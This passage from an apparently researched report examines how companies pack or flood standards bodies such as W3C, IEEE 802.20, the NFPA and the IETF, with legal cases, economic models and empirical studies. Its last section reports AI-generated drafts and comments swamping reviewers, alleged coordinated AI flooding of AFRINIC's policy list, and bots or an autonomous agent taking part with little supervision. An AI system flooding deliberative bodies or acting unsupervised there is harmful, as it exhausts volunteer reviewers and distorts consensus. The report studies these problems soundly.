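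W3C withstood the public campaign mainly because the public had no vote. That protects it equally well against fake and sincere signatures, even though many of the people who signed would have to live with the result. It offers less protection against a campaign that can pay for memberships. Opponents of EME needed 52 more votes to win. If 52 new members all qualified for the lowest fee among W3C's current examples, $1,905 a year, they would cost about $99,000 a year in total. The rule on related members would exclude a company's subsidiaries and its paid standards consultants, but it would not obviously exclude independent resellers like the ones that joined Sweden's committee in 2007.

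### What the Council has done so far

By July 2026, W3C listed ten completed cases under the Council system. Councils had overruled objections in five and upheld one, against a plan to declare obsolete a standard that lets web pages make a phone vibrate. In three cases the potential Council members adopted the staff's recommendation through a shortcut that skips the full process, and in one they left the decision to W3C's chief executive. One success in ten is less discouraging for objectors than it looks, because staff try to settle each dispute before it gets that far. W3C also expects objectors to make their own case. According to its guidance, someone who merely claims that a decision is "bad for privacy" shouldn't expect the Council to do the research.

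Advertising came up again in the objections to W3C's Privacy Principles. One objector, quoted by Lafon (2024), argued that publishers depend on advertising to pay for journalism and that advertising requires some processing of users' data. The Council overruled the remaining objections in 2025. Its task was easier than Swire and Schunter's because it didn't have to persuade advertisers to obey a browser signal.

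The most recent case concerned a draft on digital credentials, which refers readers to part of an ISO standard that they may have to pay for. The objection, which Le Hégaret (2026) posted in February, was that W3C should use the reference as leverage to get the ISO text released for free, rather than hope that ISO would do so the following year. The Council overruled it in June, relying heavily on the staff's judgement that keeping the reference was the best way forward (W3C, 2026). This single objection took four months to resolve, even though there was no campaign behind it.

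W3C is harder to flood than this suggests, because it convenes one Council for each disputed decision, however many objections it receives. If 200 people file the same complaint about one standard, staff have to read and publish 200 objections, but the Council needs to answer the argument only once. One person who challenged twenty separate decisions would cause much more work. In 2025, W3C made its shortcut easier to use, partly to deal with trivial or duplicate objections. The shortcut used to require every potential Council member to agree, and now requires 80% in favour and nobody against. Ten cases don't suggest that anyone has tried to overload the Council yet.

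## Which rules and laws stop one interest from packing a committee?

A company that bought enough W3C memberships to swing a vote might break none of W3C's rules. It could still owe antitrust damages in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 1988 that those who pack a private standards body can be liable even if they follow its procedures. A lawsuit comes after the vote, but other rules are meant to prevent packing, either by limiting how many seats an interest may hold or by counting everyone a company pays as one voter.

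### The steel industry's 230 recruits

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. Indian Head made plastic conduit and asked the NFPA to allow plastic conduit too. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could adopt or reject it.

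Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to fill the meeting with new members. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), they recruited 230 people. Allied alone brought in 155, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies paid over $100,000 for memberships, registration and attendance, or about $435 per recruit. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their opposition.

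The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, 70% of the other voters supported it (390 to 164). Packing disputes rarely produce such clear evidence that the recruits changed the result.

Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board, which refused to intervene because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without violating them. Indian Head then sued. The jury agreed that Allied had broken no NFPA rule, and found that it had acted partly out of a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise building. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade, and that it could have opposed the proposal in less restrictive ways. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples to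 $11.4 million.

### Why obeying the rules was no defence

The Noerr doctrine allows companies to lobby the government for a law that hurts their competitors without breaking antitrust law. Allied argued that packing the meeting was a form of lobbying, because legislatures routinely copied the code into law. The trial judge agreed and set the verdict aside. An appeals court reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by seven votes to two.

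Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, said the NFPA was not a legislature, because no government had given it official authority and some of its decision-makers had a financial interest in restricting competition. When such people agree on a product standard, they implicitly agree not to trade in certain products. Antitrust law tolerates this because standards can benefit buyers, but those benefits depend on procedures that keep interested members from biasing the result. An association therefore can't excuse its members' conduct by "adopting rules that fail to provide such safeguards". Allied's own lawyer had conceded that a rule giving steel companies a veto would not have protected them.

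The ruling applies when a party with an economic interest helps make the decision, in practice by voting, in an association that includes market participants. Allied was still free to present accurate evidence to the NFPA or lobby legislators directly. The FSF's email campaign at the IETF was very different, since its supporters had no votes to cast.

The court decided only that Allied had no immunity. It declined to set out when conduct inside a standards body is illegal, and Brennan called the case "close to the line". Another company accused of packing could still argue that it did not harm competition overall.

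Under the ruling, a victim may also recover much less than the harm it suffered if a standard matters mainly because a law refers to it. Allied said that most of the effect on competition came from states and cities adopting the code as law, but the jury awarded damages only for the harm the code did in the market by itself.

The U.S. Supreme Court's two dissenters, Justices White and O'Connor, worried that the threat of lawsuits would drive experts away. White pointed out that the people who understand a product best are mostly those who design, make or sell it. Even if Allied had only argued in good faith and won, he wrote, it would have risked the same lawsuit. The majority replied that its ruling did not cover mere persuasion. That distinction is sensible, but a company's engineers usually both argue and vote, so it can't always protect them.

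### Who was paying the members of IEEE 802.20?

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose 802 committee writes standards, including those for Wi-Fi. Individuals normally hold the votes in the committee's working groups and earn them by attending meetings. A company can therefore gain votes by sending more employees or paying consultants to attend.

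In 2005, a group called 802.20 was developing a mobile broadband standard. Qualcomm wanted the standard to use technology from Flarion, a smaller company it was acquiring. Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* put Qualcomm's share of the group's votes at two-thirds to three-quarters. Next TV's *802.20 Standards Work Group Halted at IEEE* reported complaints from Intel and Motorola participants that consultants were voting as a bloc for Qualcomm. The group's chair, Jerry Upton, acknowledged that he was a Qualcomm consultant.

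One appeal concerned the technology selection procedure that the group had adopted by 25 votes to 1 in September 2005. Jette, Oprescu-Surcobe and colleagues (2006), who represented Motorola, wrote in *Critical Failures the IEEE 802.20 Technology Selection Process Document* that the procedure gave companies 32 days to submit a complete proposal. A Wi-Fi group whose procedure served as the model had allowed almost 90 days. One of Qualcomm's proposals ran to 915 pages. A late change had also raised the support a proposal needed to survive the first vote, from 25% to 35%.

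Two appeal panels found fault with how Upton had handled this vote. The second, in IEEE (2006), concluded that he had given members incorrect or misleading information by indicating that his changes to the procedure were not significant. The panels also agreed that Motorola's participants had done too little work on a proposal of their own in the following months. Upton suggested that companies backing WiMAX, a rival technology, might be trying to disrupt the group, but the second panel said this was outside the scope of the appeal.

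Mills (2006), who chaired the IEEE board that oversees its standards, warned participants in May that disclosures of affiliation had been "materially incomplete" and that the 802.20 group "has become dominated". In June the board suspended the group until 1 October. *Status of 802.20* (Mills, 2006) attributes the suspension to a series of appeals and unusually bitter disputes, and to a preliminary investigation that had found a lack of transparency and possible dominance. The board also froze everyone's membership, so nobody could gain or lose a vote during the suspension.

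### From disclosure to one vote per organisation

In September 2006 the IEEE-SA board decided to replace all the 802.20 group's officers and dissolve its balloting groups, according to Converge Digest's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20*. Participants now had to disclose at each meeting who had directly or indirectly asked or paid them to take part.

IEEE sent members a letter requiring them to name the ultimate parent company of every organisation supporting them, and said it would publish the answers. Anyone who gave a false answer would lose membership of the group, and others with the same affiliation might lose privileges too. A consultant who had signed a confidentiality agreement had to get a waiver or give up the vote.

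Finding neutral people to supervise the group was also difficult. IEEE's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* lists seven members of the 802 executive committee who had to stand aside or chose to, and eleven who could stay. IEEE told those eleven to watch for domination, whether by forcing a standard through or by deliberately blocking one. The warning about blocking mattered because Qualcomm's rivals could gain from a deadlock.

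Concerns about dominance continued despite disclosure, and in July 2007 the supervisors gave each organisation a single vote, as Microwave Journal's *IEEE Modifies Balloting Procedures in IEEE 802.20* reported. The group then unanimously sent its draft to a ballot.

The email exchange *need UC-EC second for Motion to return 802.20 to individual voting rights* (Gilb, 2008) explains how voting by organisation worked in 802.20. An oversight committee decided which organisation each person belonged to, using the person's declaration and any other information it had. Each organisation named one voter and an alternate, and needed at least one person who had earned membership in the usual way. In the later ballot outside the working group, everybody voted, but the oversight committee sorted the voters into blocs and calculated a net vote for each bloc.

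IEEE approved the standard in June 2008 (Gilb, 2008, *Motion to return 802.20 to individual voting rights*). In *E-MAIL BALLOT*, the new chair, Greenspan, wrote that the group's voting method had "worked very well". The method did get a divided group to finish, but it came too late for some participants. KDDI, a Japanese operator, had withdrawn in January 2006 after failing to merge its idea with a complete proposal. Motorola's participants had withheld their proposal because they didn't expect fair treatment, and had since taken some of their ideas to 3GPP.

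The remedy also delayed the work, which Qualcomm had hoped to finish by the end of 2006. An analyst told Next TV that the suspension removed a competitor to mobile WiMAX, at least for a while. Even a justified complaint about dominance can help a rival that mainly wants the work to stop.

### Rules that apply before anyone complains

Most standards bodies have rules on openness and balance, according to *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021). The most specific rules in the United States come from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits other bodies to write American National Standards.

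ANSI forbids any single interest category, individual or organisation to dominate the standards process. Dominance means using superior leverage, strength or representation to deny other views fair consideration. This rule is compulsory, but ANSI requires a test for dominance only if somebody affected by the standard complains in writing.

The balance rule is softer than the rule against dominance. By ANSI's traditional measure, no interest category should hold more than one-third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. A committee that misses the target has to look for members from other categories, and ANSI may approve a different measure. AARST (2026), which writes standards on radon gas, makes the same distinction. Under its procedures, the process "shall not be dominated", but no category "should" hold more than one-third of the seats.

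ANSI also requires an appeals process, and the NFPA's became much stronger after it failed Indian Head. In 1980 the NFPA's board turned Indian Head away because nobody had broken a rule. In a dispute over the 1996 electrical code, however, the NFPA's Standards Council overruled a panel because it thought the panel's restrictions on non-metallic wiring in places of assembly were unfair. Allied Tube was among those who objected. EC&M's *NEC survives ANSI appeal* recounts the NFPA's argument that antitrust law required it to police committees that might include financially interested members. ANSI's reviewers backed the NFPA. Indian Head's lawsuit may therefore have had a useful effect, but the change also moved power from the committee to the council. One opponent complained that the council could overrule a panel without finding any wrongdoing.

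The World Trade Organization's six principles for international standards are more general:

- Transparency: a body should publish its plans and drafts in time for people to comment.
- Openness: relevant bodies from all WTO members should be able to take part without discrimination.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process should not favour a particular supplier, country or region, and should try to reconcile conflicting arguments.
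- Effectiveness and relevance: standards should meet real regulatory or market needs and not distort competition.
- Coherence: international bodies should avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
- Development dimension: bodies should help developing countries to take part.

None of these principles limits how many seats one interest may hold. Openness can even help a company recruit participants in many countries, while impartiality gives its opponents grounds to object to what those recruits do.

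In the United States, Circular A-119 from the White House budget office directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless doing so would be illegal or impractical. To qualify, a standards body needs openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The circular's 2016 revision describes balance as meaningful involvement by a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating the decisions, but it also sets no numerical limit. Agencies may also use private standards from bodies that don't meet these conditions, so the circular mostly encourages balance rather than enforcing it.

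A 2004 law gives standards bodies another reason to follow these principles. As Baron and Larouche (2019) explain, courts must weigh the benefits of a body's standards work against its harm to competition, and a body that has notified the authorities doesn't pay triple damages. This protection doesn't cover the companies taking part, so a company that packs a committee still faces triple damages. It is less clear how balanced a body must be to qualify. Baron and Larouche found few precedents and thought the Justice Department had interpreted balance too narrowly in a 2019 case.

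### Thirty seats and fourteen friends

Suppose the door-lock committee has 30 seats and is writing a safety standard under ANSI's traditional measure. Lock manufacturers may hold at most ten seats, or one-third. If five more manufacturers want to join, the committee must first recruit ten members from other categories, so that manufacturers hold 15 of 45 seats.

Suppose also that a draft needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If all ten manufacturers oppose it and the other 20 members support it, the draft just passes. If one of the 20 abstains, support falls to 19 of 29, or 65.5%, and the draft fails. So even when the limit works as intended, a united category can block a standard with one abstention from outside it, though it needs ten more votes to pass one.

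Now suppose manufacturer A has friends in other categories.

| Category | Seats | Linked to A | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 10 | 4 | A, two subsidiaries and a parts supplier |
| Users | 6 | 2 | Landlords with large contracts with A |
| Installers | 5 | 3 | Firms whose attendance A pays for |
| Special experts | 4 | 3 | Consultants A pays |
| Testing laboratories | 3 | 2 | Laboratories that depend on A for most of their income |
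| Regulators | 2 | 0 | None |
| Total | 30 | 14 | |

No category holds more than one-third of the seats, yet A has links to 14 of the 30 members (47%). If those 14 vote together, they can block any draft, and they need only six more votes to pass one. Somebody could complain to ANSI that A dominates the committee, but they would first have to find out about the links.

The membership categories that committees use leave room for packing. A 2026 ANSI notice lists nine categories for an NFPA standard, including manufacturers, users, installers, special experts, and research and testing. Another ANSI notice, about nuclear reactors in space, puts designers, manufacturers and consultants in separate categories. Finer categories make each group easier to describe, but they also give a company more places to put its allies.

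Under IEEE's approach in 802.20, A would share one vote with its two subsidiaries, the three consultants and the three installers, because it owns them or pays for their participation. That would leave 22 votes, six of them linked to A, and A would need two more to block a draft. The parts supplier, landlords and laboratories would keep their own votes because they pay for their own participation, even if they would be reluctant to upset A. The same rule would have required the partners that joined Sweden's Office Open XML committee to disclose any financial support from Microsoft, but not the fact that they sold its software.

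No rule can sort all these people correctly. A landlord may support A's draft because A's locks work well, and a consultant with five clients may agree with none of them. Anyone measuring company influence on the European committee for AI standards also has to decide how to count consultants. Rules based on who paid for a person's participation at least rely on facts that someone can check, while rules based on loyalty would require guessing.

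### Lawsuits come late

Indian Head lost the vote in 1980, sued in 1981, reached trial in 1985 and won in the Supreme Court in June 1988. By then the NFPA had approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in the 1984 code and for all buildings in the 1987 code. The lawsuit could compensate Indian Head, but it didn't get plastic conduit into the 1981 code.

The threat of damages may still deter a company that weighs the risk, since the tripled award was more than a hundred times the roughly $100,000 that the steel industry's recruits cost. But that threat depends on a victim with lost profits to claim and enough money for seven years in court, as Indian Head had. A tenants' association that lost a vote on safer locks would probably have neither.

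## Does weight of numbers buy the result, or only delay?

Indian Head could afford seven years in court, but many participants in a standards committee can't keep attending meetings for another seven months. A company with enough staff may win just by outlasting them. Economists have modelled this kind of contest and studied the IETF's records for signs of it. They found that commercial conflict slows a committee down considerably. There is much weaker evidence that extra people or documents change what a committee adopts, except where votes are counted.

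### Waiting for the other side to give up

In a war of attrition, two sides want the same prize, and both lose more the longer they wait for the other to concede. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) credits Farrell and Saloner (1988) with first applying this idea to standards.

Suppose two manufacturers on the door-lock committee want different formats for the digital key. Each would earn an extra $10 million if the committee chose its format, and each loses $0.5 million for every month without a standard. They can't find a compromise, and neither can pay the other to give in.

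If the prize is worth v and each month of delay costs c, the expected gain from waiting another month is p × v, where p is the probability that the rival concedes during that month. The gain equals the cost when p = c/v, or 5% in this case. The company would certainly stay if the rival were more likely than that to concede, and would leave at once if the rival were less likely to. Since both companies are in the same position, each concedes at a rate of 5% a month. The combined rate is 10% a month, so the contest lasts v/(2c), or 10 months, on average.

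If the prize doubles to $20 million, each company concedes at a rate of only 2.5% a month, and the average contest lasts 20 months. The chance that the committee is still deadlocked after two years rises from 9% to 30%, even though the locks are the same.

The contest also uses up the whole prize, because over ten months the companies lose $5 million each, which together equals the winner's gain. A coin toss on the first day would have given each the same chance of winning at no cost. Farrell and Saloner likewise concluded that an immediate random choice is better than a war of attrition between equal sides.

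The formula doesn't include the number of people on each side. Extra delegates matter only if they change the prize or the cost of waiting, for example by sending so many messages that the rival has to hire someone to answer them. But the formula gives an odd result for unequal sides. If company A floods company B with messages and doubles B's monthly cost to $1 million, A should concede at a rate of 10% a month and B still at 5%. A would lose two times out of three, because B would put up with the higher cost only if A were more likely to give in.

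In practice, B would probably leave. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) expects large differences in technology, resources or incentives to settle a contest quickly in the stronger side's favour. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to a fight between two large companies, but a poor one when a large company faces a tenants' association. The association might give up so early that the records would show no delay.

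### When the better proposal wins

The outcome of a long argument, unlike that of a coin toss, might depend on the quality of the proposals. To study this, Farrell and Simcoe (2012) assumed that each company knows how good its own proposal is but not how good its rival's is. Both companies gain more from a better standard, but the one whose proposal wins gets a larger share. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as (W − L)/L, where W is the winner's share and L is the loser's.

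A company with a good proposal has more to gain by winning, while what it gets by conceding depends only on its rival's proposal. It therefore holds out longer than a company with a bad proposal would, and the better proposal wins. The delay is very short if winner and loser gain almost equally, and it grows with vested interest.

The table applies their formulas to four cases, assuming a proposal's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each result is the quality of the chosen proposal, reduced by the value lost while waiting.

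| Quality of the two proposals | Winner's share compared with loser's | Wait until one side concedes | Toss a coin at once | Wait a while, then let a neutral party choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | 1.5 times | 90 | 50 on average | 90 |
| 80 and 90 | 1.5 times | 54 | 85 on average | 74 on average |
| 10 and 90 | 3 times | 88 | 50 on average | 88 |
| 80 and 90 | 3 times | 12 | 85 on average | 78 on average |

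Waiting works well when one of the two proposals is bad, because its sponsor soon gives up. When both are good, both sponsors hold out, and the committee loses 40% or more of the standard's value to delay while it finds out which proposal is slightly better.

A neutral party can avoid most of that loss without knowing which proposal is better. It waits until the sponsors of weak proposals have dropped out, then picks one of the remaining proposals at random. In the first two rows, it should step in once the sponsor of any proposal below 50 would have dropped out. In the last two, where the stakes are higher and waiting is more wasteful, it should step in sooner, at a threshold of 20.

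The neutral party might be a government with a deadline, a large customer, or a committee member with the deciding vote. This is an argument for balance rules that bring in members with no stake in either proposal, but it fails if those members are secretly linked to one side, like company A's fourteen friends. Farrell and Simcoe also considered adopting any proposal that gets two votes, since a sponsor that had already conceded could then break the tie. They warned that this rule would be easy to manipulate because rival coalitions differ in size and influence.

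Farrell and Simcoe's result depends on quality being the only reason to hold out. They acknowledged that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so a war of attrition may favour large firms' proposals. If a company outlasts its opponents because it has more money, its win is not evidence that its technology is better.

They also assumed that both sides would rather have either standard than none. That probably wasn't true of the advertisers in W3C's Do Not Track group, who lost little by waiting. Even companies that do want a standard can fail to get one. An IEEE group on ultra-wideband radio disbanded after three years because its two factions could not agree.

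Farrell and Simcoe argue that meeting more often would not help much, because the companies are mostly waiting for each other to concede rather than running out of time to talk. They had more hope for rules that reduce what the winner gains, such as requiring companies to license their patents on reasonable terms.

### How much commercial conflict slowed the IETF

In a 2012 study, Simcoe tested whether higher stakes slow a real committee, using 2,601 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Over that period, the internet went from an academic network to a large business, and the private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about 50% to more than 80%.

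He measured commercial interest with what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. For each draft, this was the percentage of email domains on the working group's mailing list during the previous year that ended in .com or .net, with separate rules for other countries. He then measured the time from a draft's first version to its last.

Commercial groups might also be slower because they work on harder problems. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with the Informational and Experimental documents that the same groups published. Both kinds go through the same review, but companies have less reason to fight over a document that the IETF doesn't endorse. Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595.

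His main estimate, from 773 standards and 393 other documents, was that each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents. A 30-point increase, roughly what happened during the 1990s, would add about eight months. When he compared only documents from the same working group, the estimate fell to 5.4 days a point. When he allowed for authors moving controversial drafts off the standards track, it rose to 12.3, though with a much wider margin of error. The effect was strongest for applications and data transport, where companies were developing new products.

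The direction of this result is convincing because it holds under several methods. Its size is less certain, partly because Simcoe assumed that nobody fights over documents outside the standards track. People fought hard over both TLS documents discussed earlier, although one ended up as Experimental and the other was meant to be Informational. If such fights were also common in his data, he probably underestimated the effect.

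The study also provides little evidence about packing. The ratio counts domains, so a company that sent ten more employees to a mailing list would barely change it. Simcoe measured how much commercial organisations had at stake, and his data don't identify coordinated campaigns. He also didn't show that the extra months were wasted. In an earlier version of his paper, he found that later documents cited slow standards more often, which could mean that the delay improved the standards or that people argue longer about important ones.

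### What predicts whether a draft succeeds

*The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed test of who gets their way at the IETF. The researchers tried to predict which of 11,632 drafts working groups had adopted, based on what each draft's authors had done in the previous five years. Working groups had adopted 17% of the drafts, meaning that they agreed to work on them. About three-quarters of adopted drafts eventually become RFCs.

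They scored each prediction by its AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen adopted draft above a randomly chosen rejected one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the model knew about the authors | AUC |
|---|---|
| How many were among the best-connected participants | 0.66 |
| How well connected they were | 0.66 |
| How many emails they had sent | 0.63 |
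| Whether they worked for one of 20 prominent organisations | 0.61 |
| How many authors the draft had | 0.58 |
| How many drafts they had submitted | 0.50 |
| All of these and several similar measures | 0.69 |

In this study, a well-connected participant is someone who links many others through chains of email replies. If a draft's best-connected author was one standard deviation above average, its odds of adoption were about 18% higher, other things being equal. For a typical draft, that raises the chance of adoption from roughly 17% to 19.5%. Having an author from Cisco or AT&T also improved the odds, and having one from China Mobile slightly reduced them.

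The number of drafts an author had submitted did not, on its own, help predict whether a draft would be adopted. Flooding could still produce more adoptions in total. If each draft has a 17% chance whatever its author's record, someone who submits twenty can expect three or four adoptions, while someone who submits one will probably get none. The study also averages over ordinary authors, few of whom were trying to flood the process.

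More recent work on the IETF has mostly measured participation and discussion, which are easier to observe than influence. *Two Decades of IETF Affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) identified 6,940 organisations in records from 2001 to 2023. The number of organisations taking part was stable while the number of individuals fell, and participation stayed about as unequal. These findings give no sign that a few companies crowded out the rest, but they don't show whose text the groups adopted.

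Ramirez (2025), in *Behind the drafts*, needed at least 100 messages of discussion about a draft to predict its outcome. Most weak drafts probably fail before they draw that many, so this doesn't show that a hundred messages help a draft.

Persistence may matter more than either count. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino's *Learning When to Quit* (working paper 2018, journal article 2025) estimated that 60% of IETF proposals were good enough to publish but that only a third of those survived review. Experienced authors, and authors whose drafts got more attention, found out sooner whether their idea was good. A company that can pay someone through several more revisions therefore has an advantage over a volunteer with an equally good draft.

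In *An NLP-Driven Analysis of Technical Contributions and Governance Influence in 5G*, Xu (2025) used language models to sort 3GPP change requests for a recent set of 5G specifications by impact. Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson led. The United States had more influence through chair posts and similar roles than its technical work would suggest, and Xu interpreted this as a deliberate focus on controlling procedure. But Xu counted the posts themselves as influence, so the result can't show that American chairs changed any text.

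An older study of 3GPP, *Competing through cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008), came closer to describing how influence builds up. It followed companies over time and found that those active in outside industry consortia contributed more to new specifications. Once a company was central to 3GPP's committees, it could also shape the result through change requests. On this account, a company gains more from years of alliances than from suddenly submitting many documents.

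### Strong engineering firms also send more people

A company with more engineers has more to submit, as Huawei does. It will also supply more chairs and have more of its text adopted, even if every group judges proposals only on merit. None of these studies independently measured the quality of each proposal, so some of what looks like influence is probably competence.

Being well connected may also help someone become a working group chair, result from holding the post, or both. Khare and colleagues found that 87.5% of new chairs had been among the best-connected fifth of mailing-list participants in the year before they took the post, and that they became even better connected in the year after.

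Perkins, Castro and colleagues (2026) warn in *Analysing Internet Standards Data* that counts of messages, authors, attendance or leadership posts don't directly measure influence. They add that informal talks and trust leave few records. Even counting a company's people is difficult, because the IETF's database contained 282 versions of the name "Huawei" in May 2026.

A better test would need an event that changed the number of contributions without changing the engineering behind them. 3GPP's 2017 cap on contributions might be one. If submitting more papers gets more text adopted, the companies that had submitted the most per agenda item should have lost some of their share of the adopted text after the cap, compared with companies that had always submitted one. If their share stayed the same, the extra papers probably hadn't helped them. None of the studies above makes that comparison.

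### How far numbers matter

People who think numbers matter can point to the plastic conduit vote, where 230 recruits almost certainly reversed a result decided by four votes. They can also argue that a company doesn't need to win a vote if it can wait. Its employees can revise drafts for years, build connections, and then become the chairs who judge whether everyone else agrees. This would appear in the statistics as ordinary success by experienced people.

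But volume is only weakly linked to success at the IETF, where anyone can send as many drafts and messages as they like. Email counts predicted adoption a little worse than connections did, and draft counts didn't predict it at all. In December 2025, the chairs of the TLS group refused to publish standalone ML-KEM even though the largest group of participants wanted it. Even at ISO, where countries vote, Office Open XML would have passed in March 2008 without the eleven late upgrades.

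The case that numbers decide the result is much stronger where a body counts votes and the vote is close. Where a chair weighs arguments instead, and does so properly, a sudden crowd mostly causes delay. Staff who stay for years are more likely to affect the text, but their influence is also the hardest to separate from their skill.

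## What changes when language models write the drafts and comments?

At the IETF, people who submitted more drafts were no more likely to get any given one adopted, but the effort of writing limited how many they sent. Language models have mostly removed that limit. Anyone can now produce a plausible specification or a polite three-page objection in a few minutes, while volunteers still need as long as before to judge whether it makes sense. Since early 2026, participants in several bodies have complained about such text. Most of it seems to come from individuals acting alone, but it takes up reviewers' time just as a coordinated campaign would.

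### Writing is nearly free, reading is not

Suppose someone posts a message to a list with 300 readers, and each of them spends five minutes on it, for a total of 25 hours. If the sender took two hours to write the message, the readers spent about twelve times as long on it as the sender did. If a model wrote it from a prompt that took two minutes to type, they spent 750 times as long. Many subscribers would skip it, but even 30 readers would lose two and a half hours between them.

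Drafts take longer to read than messages. Suppose an IETF working group meets three times a year and can review 20 drafts between meetings. In one case, it receives 24 serious drafts per cycle. In the other, it also receives 24 model-written drafts that turn out to be worthless.

| | 24 drafts per cycle | 48 drafts per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Unread after one cycle | 4 | 28 |
| Unread after a year | 12 | 84 |
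| Serious drafts reviewed per cycle, if the group picks at random | 20 | 10 |

A group that falls four drafts behind can ask some authors to merge their proposals, but 84 unread drafts amount to more than four cycles of work. Internet-Drafts expire after six months, which clears some of the backlog, but an author with a language model can easily post a new version.

The damage depends on how quickly reviewers can recognise a worthless draft. In the second case, finding one serious draft takes two quick looks on average, followed by one full review. If a quick look takes a fraction s of the time of a full review, the group reviews 20/(1 + 2s) serious drafts per cycle. When s is one-tenth, that is nearly 17. When s is one-half, it is 10, no better than picking at random. Clumsy machine-written drafts therefore do modest harm, and fluent ones whose flaws show only on close reading do much more.

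Working groups tend to start with drafts from people they know, which saves time but makes newcomers wait longer as submissions increase. Well-connected authors already had better odds of adoption before language models arrived, and a large volume of weak drafts would probably increase that advantage.

### Complaints on three mailing lists

On 7 February 2026, Nick Hilliard told the IETF's general discussion list that a couple of his working groups had been getting badly thought-out emails that looked pasted from a language model. Kathleen Moriarty (2026), in *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, replied that she tells her students she can't be the first person to read their assignments, and that AI-generated work they haven't checked usually takes her much longer to deal with.

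In the same thread, Snijders (2026) reported that several groups had received AI-generated drafts and then AI-generated reviews of those drafts, apparently from different "people" (his quotation marks). He called the messages "jarringly fake-polite" and thought they could easily turn into a "volumetric attack" on working groups, because they take much less effort to send than to read.

Wilton (2026), an engineer at Cisco, disagreed that this was necessarily a serious problem. AI had written most of a guidelines draft he had just submitted, and he thought it had produced a better first draft than he would have, and faster. He had corrected the text and told his reviewers where it came from. He expected people who sent rubbish to lose their colleagues' respect. Snijders replied that nothing would happen to them. Reputation probably restrains a regular participant like Wilton, but it can't do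 much to restrain a stranger who has no reputation in the group.

In April, participants on the mailing list of W3C's Credentials Community Group, which works on digital identity documents, had a similar argument under the title "The Slopification of the CCG". One of them, Christoph Dorn, replied with an essay he had asked a model to write, *Directional Judgement and Computational Synthesis* (Dorn 2026). He included his prompt, which was about 135 words. The essay is more than 2,000 words, so it takes at least ten minutes to read, and checking its references would take much longer.

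Dorn prompted the model to argue from the viewpoint of "our architecture without using our terminology". Readers could see from the prompt that the supposedly general analysis was also meant to support Dorn's own approach, which they would otherwise have had to work out for themselves. Dorn was open about all of this, but the essay still took up list members' time.

The generated text also describes an autonomous AI agent called Morrow posting technical replies in two of the group's discussions. That may well be true, but because a model wrote it, anyone who wants to rely on it has to check the archive. The next day, Dorn apologised for "spamming the list" and said he hadn't meant to. Allen (2026), in *A Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Standards Work*, replied that he spends about 80% of his own time with these tools compressing their output.

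The third argument took place at AFRINIC, which allocates internet addresses in Africa. AFRINIC doesn't write technical standards, but it makes policy by consensus on an open mailing list. In July 2026, one subscriber complained that the list had been very hard to follow for two or three days and that this would discourage people from taking part. Another, Mike Silber, suspected that some senders wanted to overwhelm and frustrate other participants until they withdrew. He called it a precedent for "AI generated DDoS attacks" on the policy process. A DDoS attack knocks a website offline by sending it too much traffic.

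Gugu Dhlamini, another participant, objected that people mainly raised AI use against opponents of the proposed policies. Dhlamini wanted moderators to act against flooding by anyone, but to leave alone real participants who used AI to translate or organise their own views. Alston (2026), in *Writing tools*, replied that he didn't mind the use of AI itself, but he alleged "clear coordination" to derail consensus. He said random individuals were sending AI-generated posts and, judging by their LinkedIn profiles, seemed to have no connection with the industry.

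### How much of it is there?

In July 2026, two speakers addressed the question at the standards-research group of the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research counterpart. In *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, Nottingham said that AI-generated drafts were flooding working groups, that participants were sending long AI-assisted messages, and that some bots seemed to be taking part with little or no supervision. He is a good witness because he works for the internet company Cloudflare, sits on the Internet Architecture Board and has followed the IETF since well before the 2009 patent campaign. But he reported impressions and gave no counts.

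Jiménez (2026), in *Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts*, looked for signs of AI writing in 1,473 drafts from January to April 2026. He calculated statistics such as average word length and the density of filler phrases, then gave them to four language models with an excerpt of each draft. The models scored the prose from 0 to 10 on uniformity, hedging, specificity, depth and originality. He found limited signs of machine-like style, which didn't seem to be growing, though he thought it was too early to be sure. He concluded that AI use in drafting appeared to be more common but that authors were probably editing the text before submitting it.

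His method can't identify who wrote a draft. He told the models to lean towards "probably human" and considers the results too lenient. The method also mistakes some human writing for AI writing, because technical prose is formal anyway and non-native English sets off the detector.

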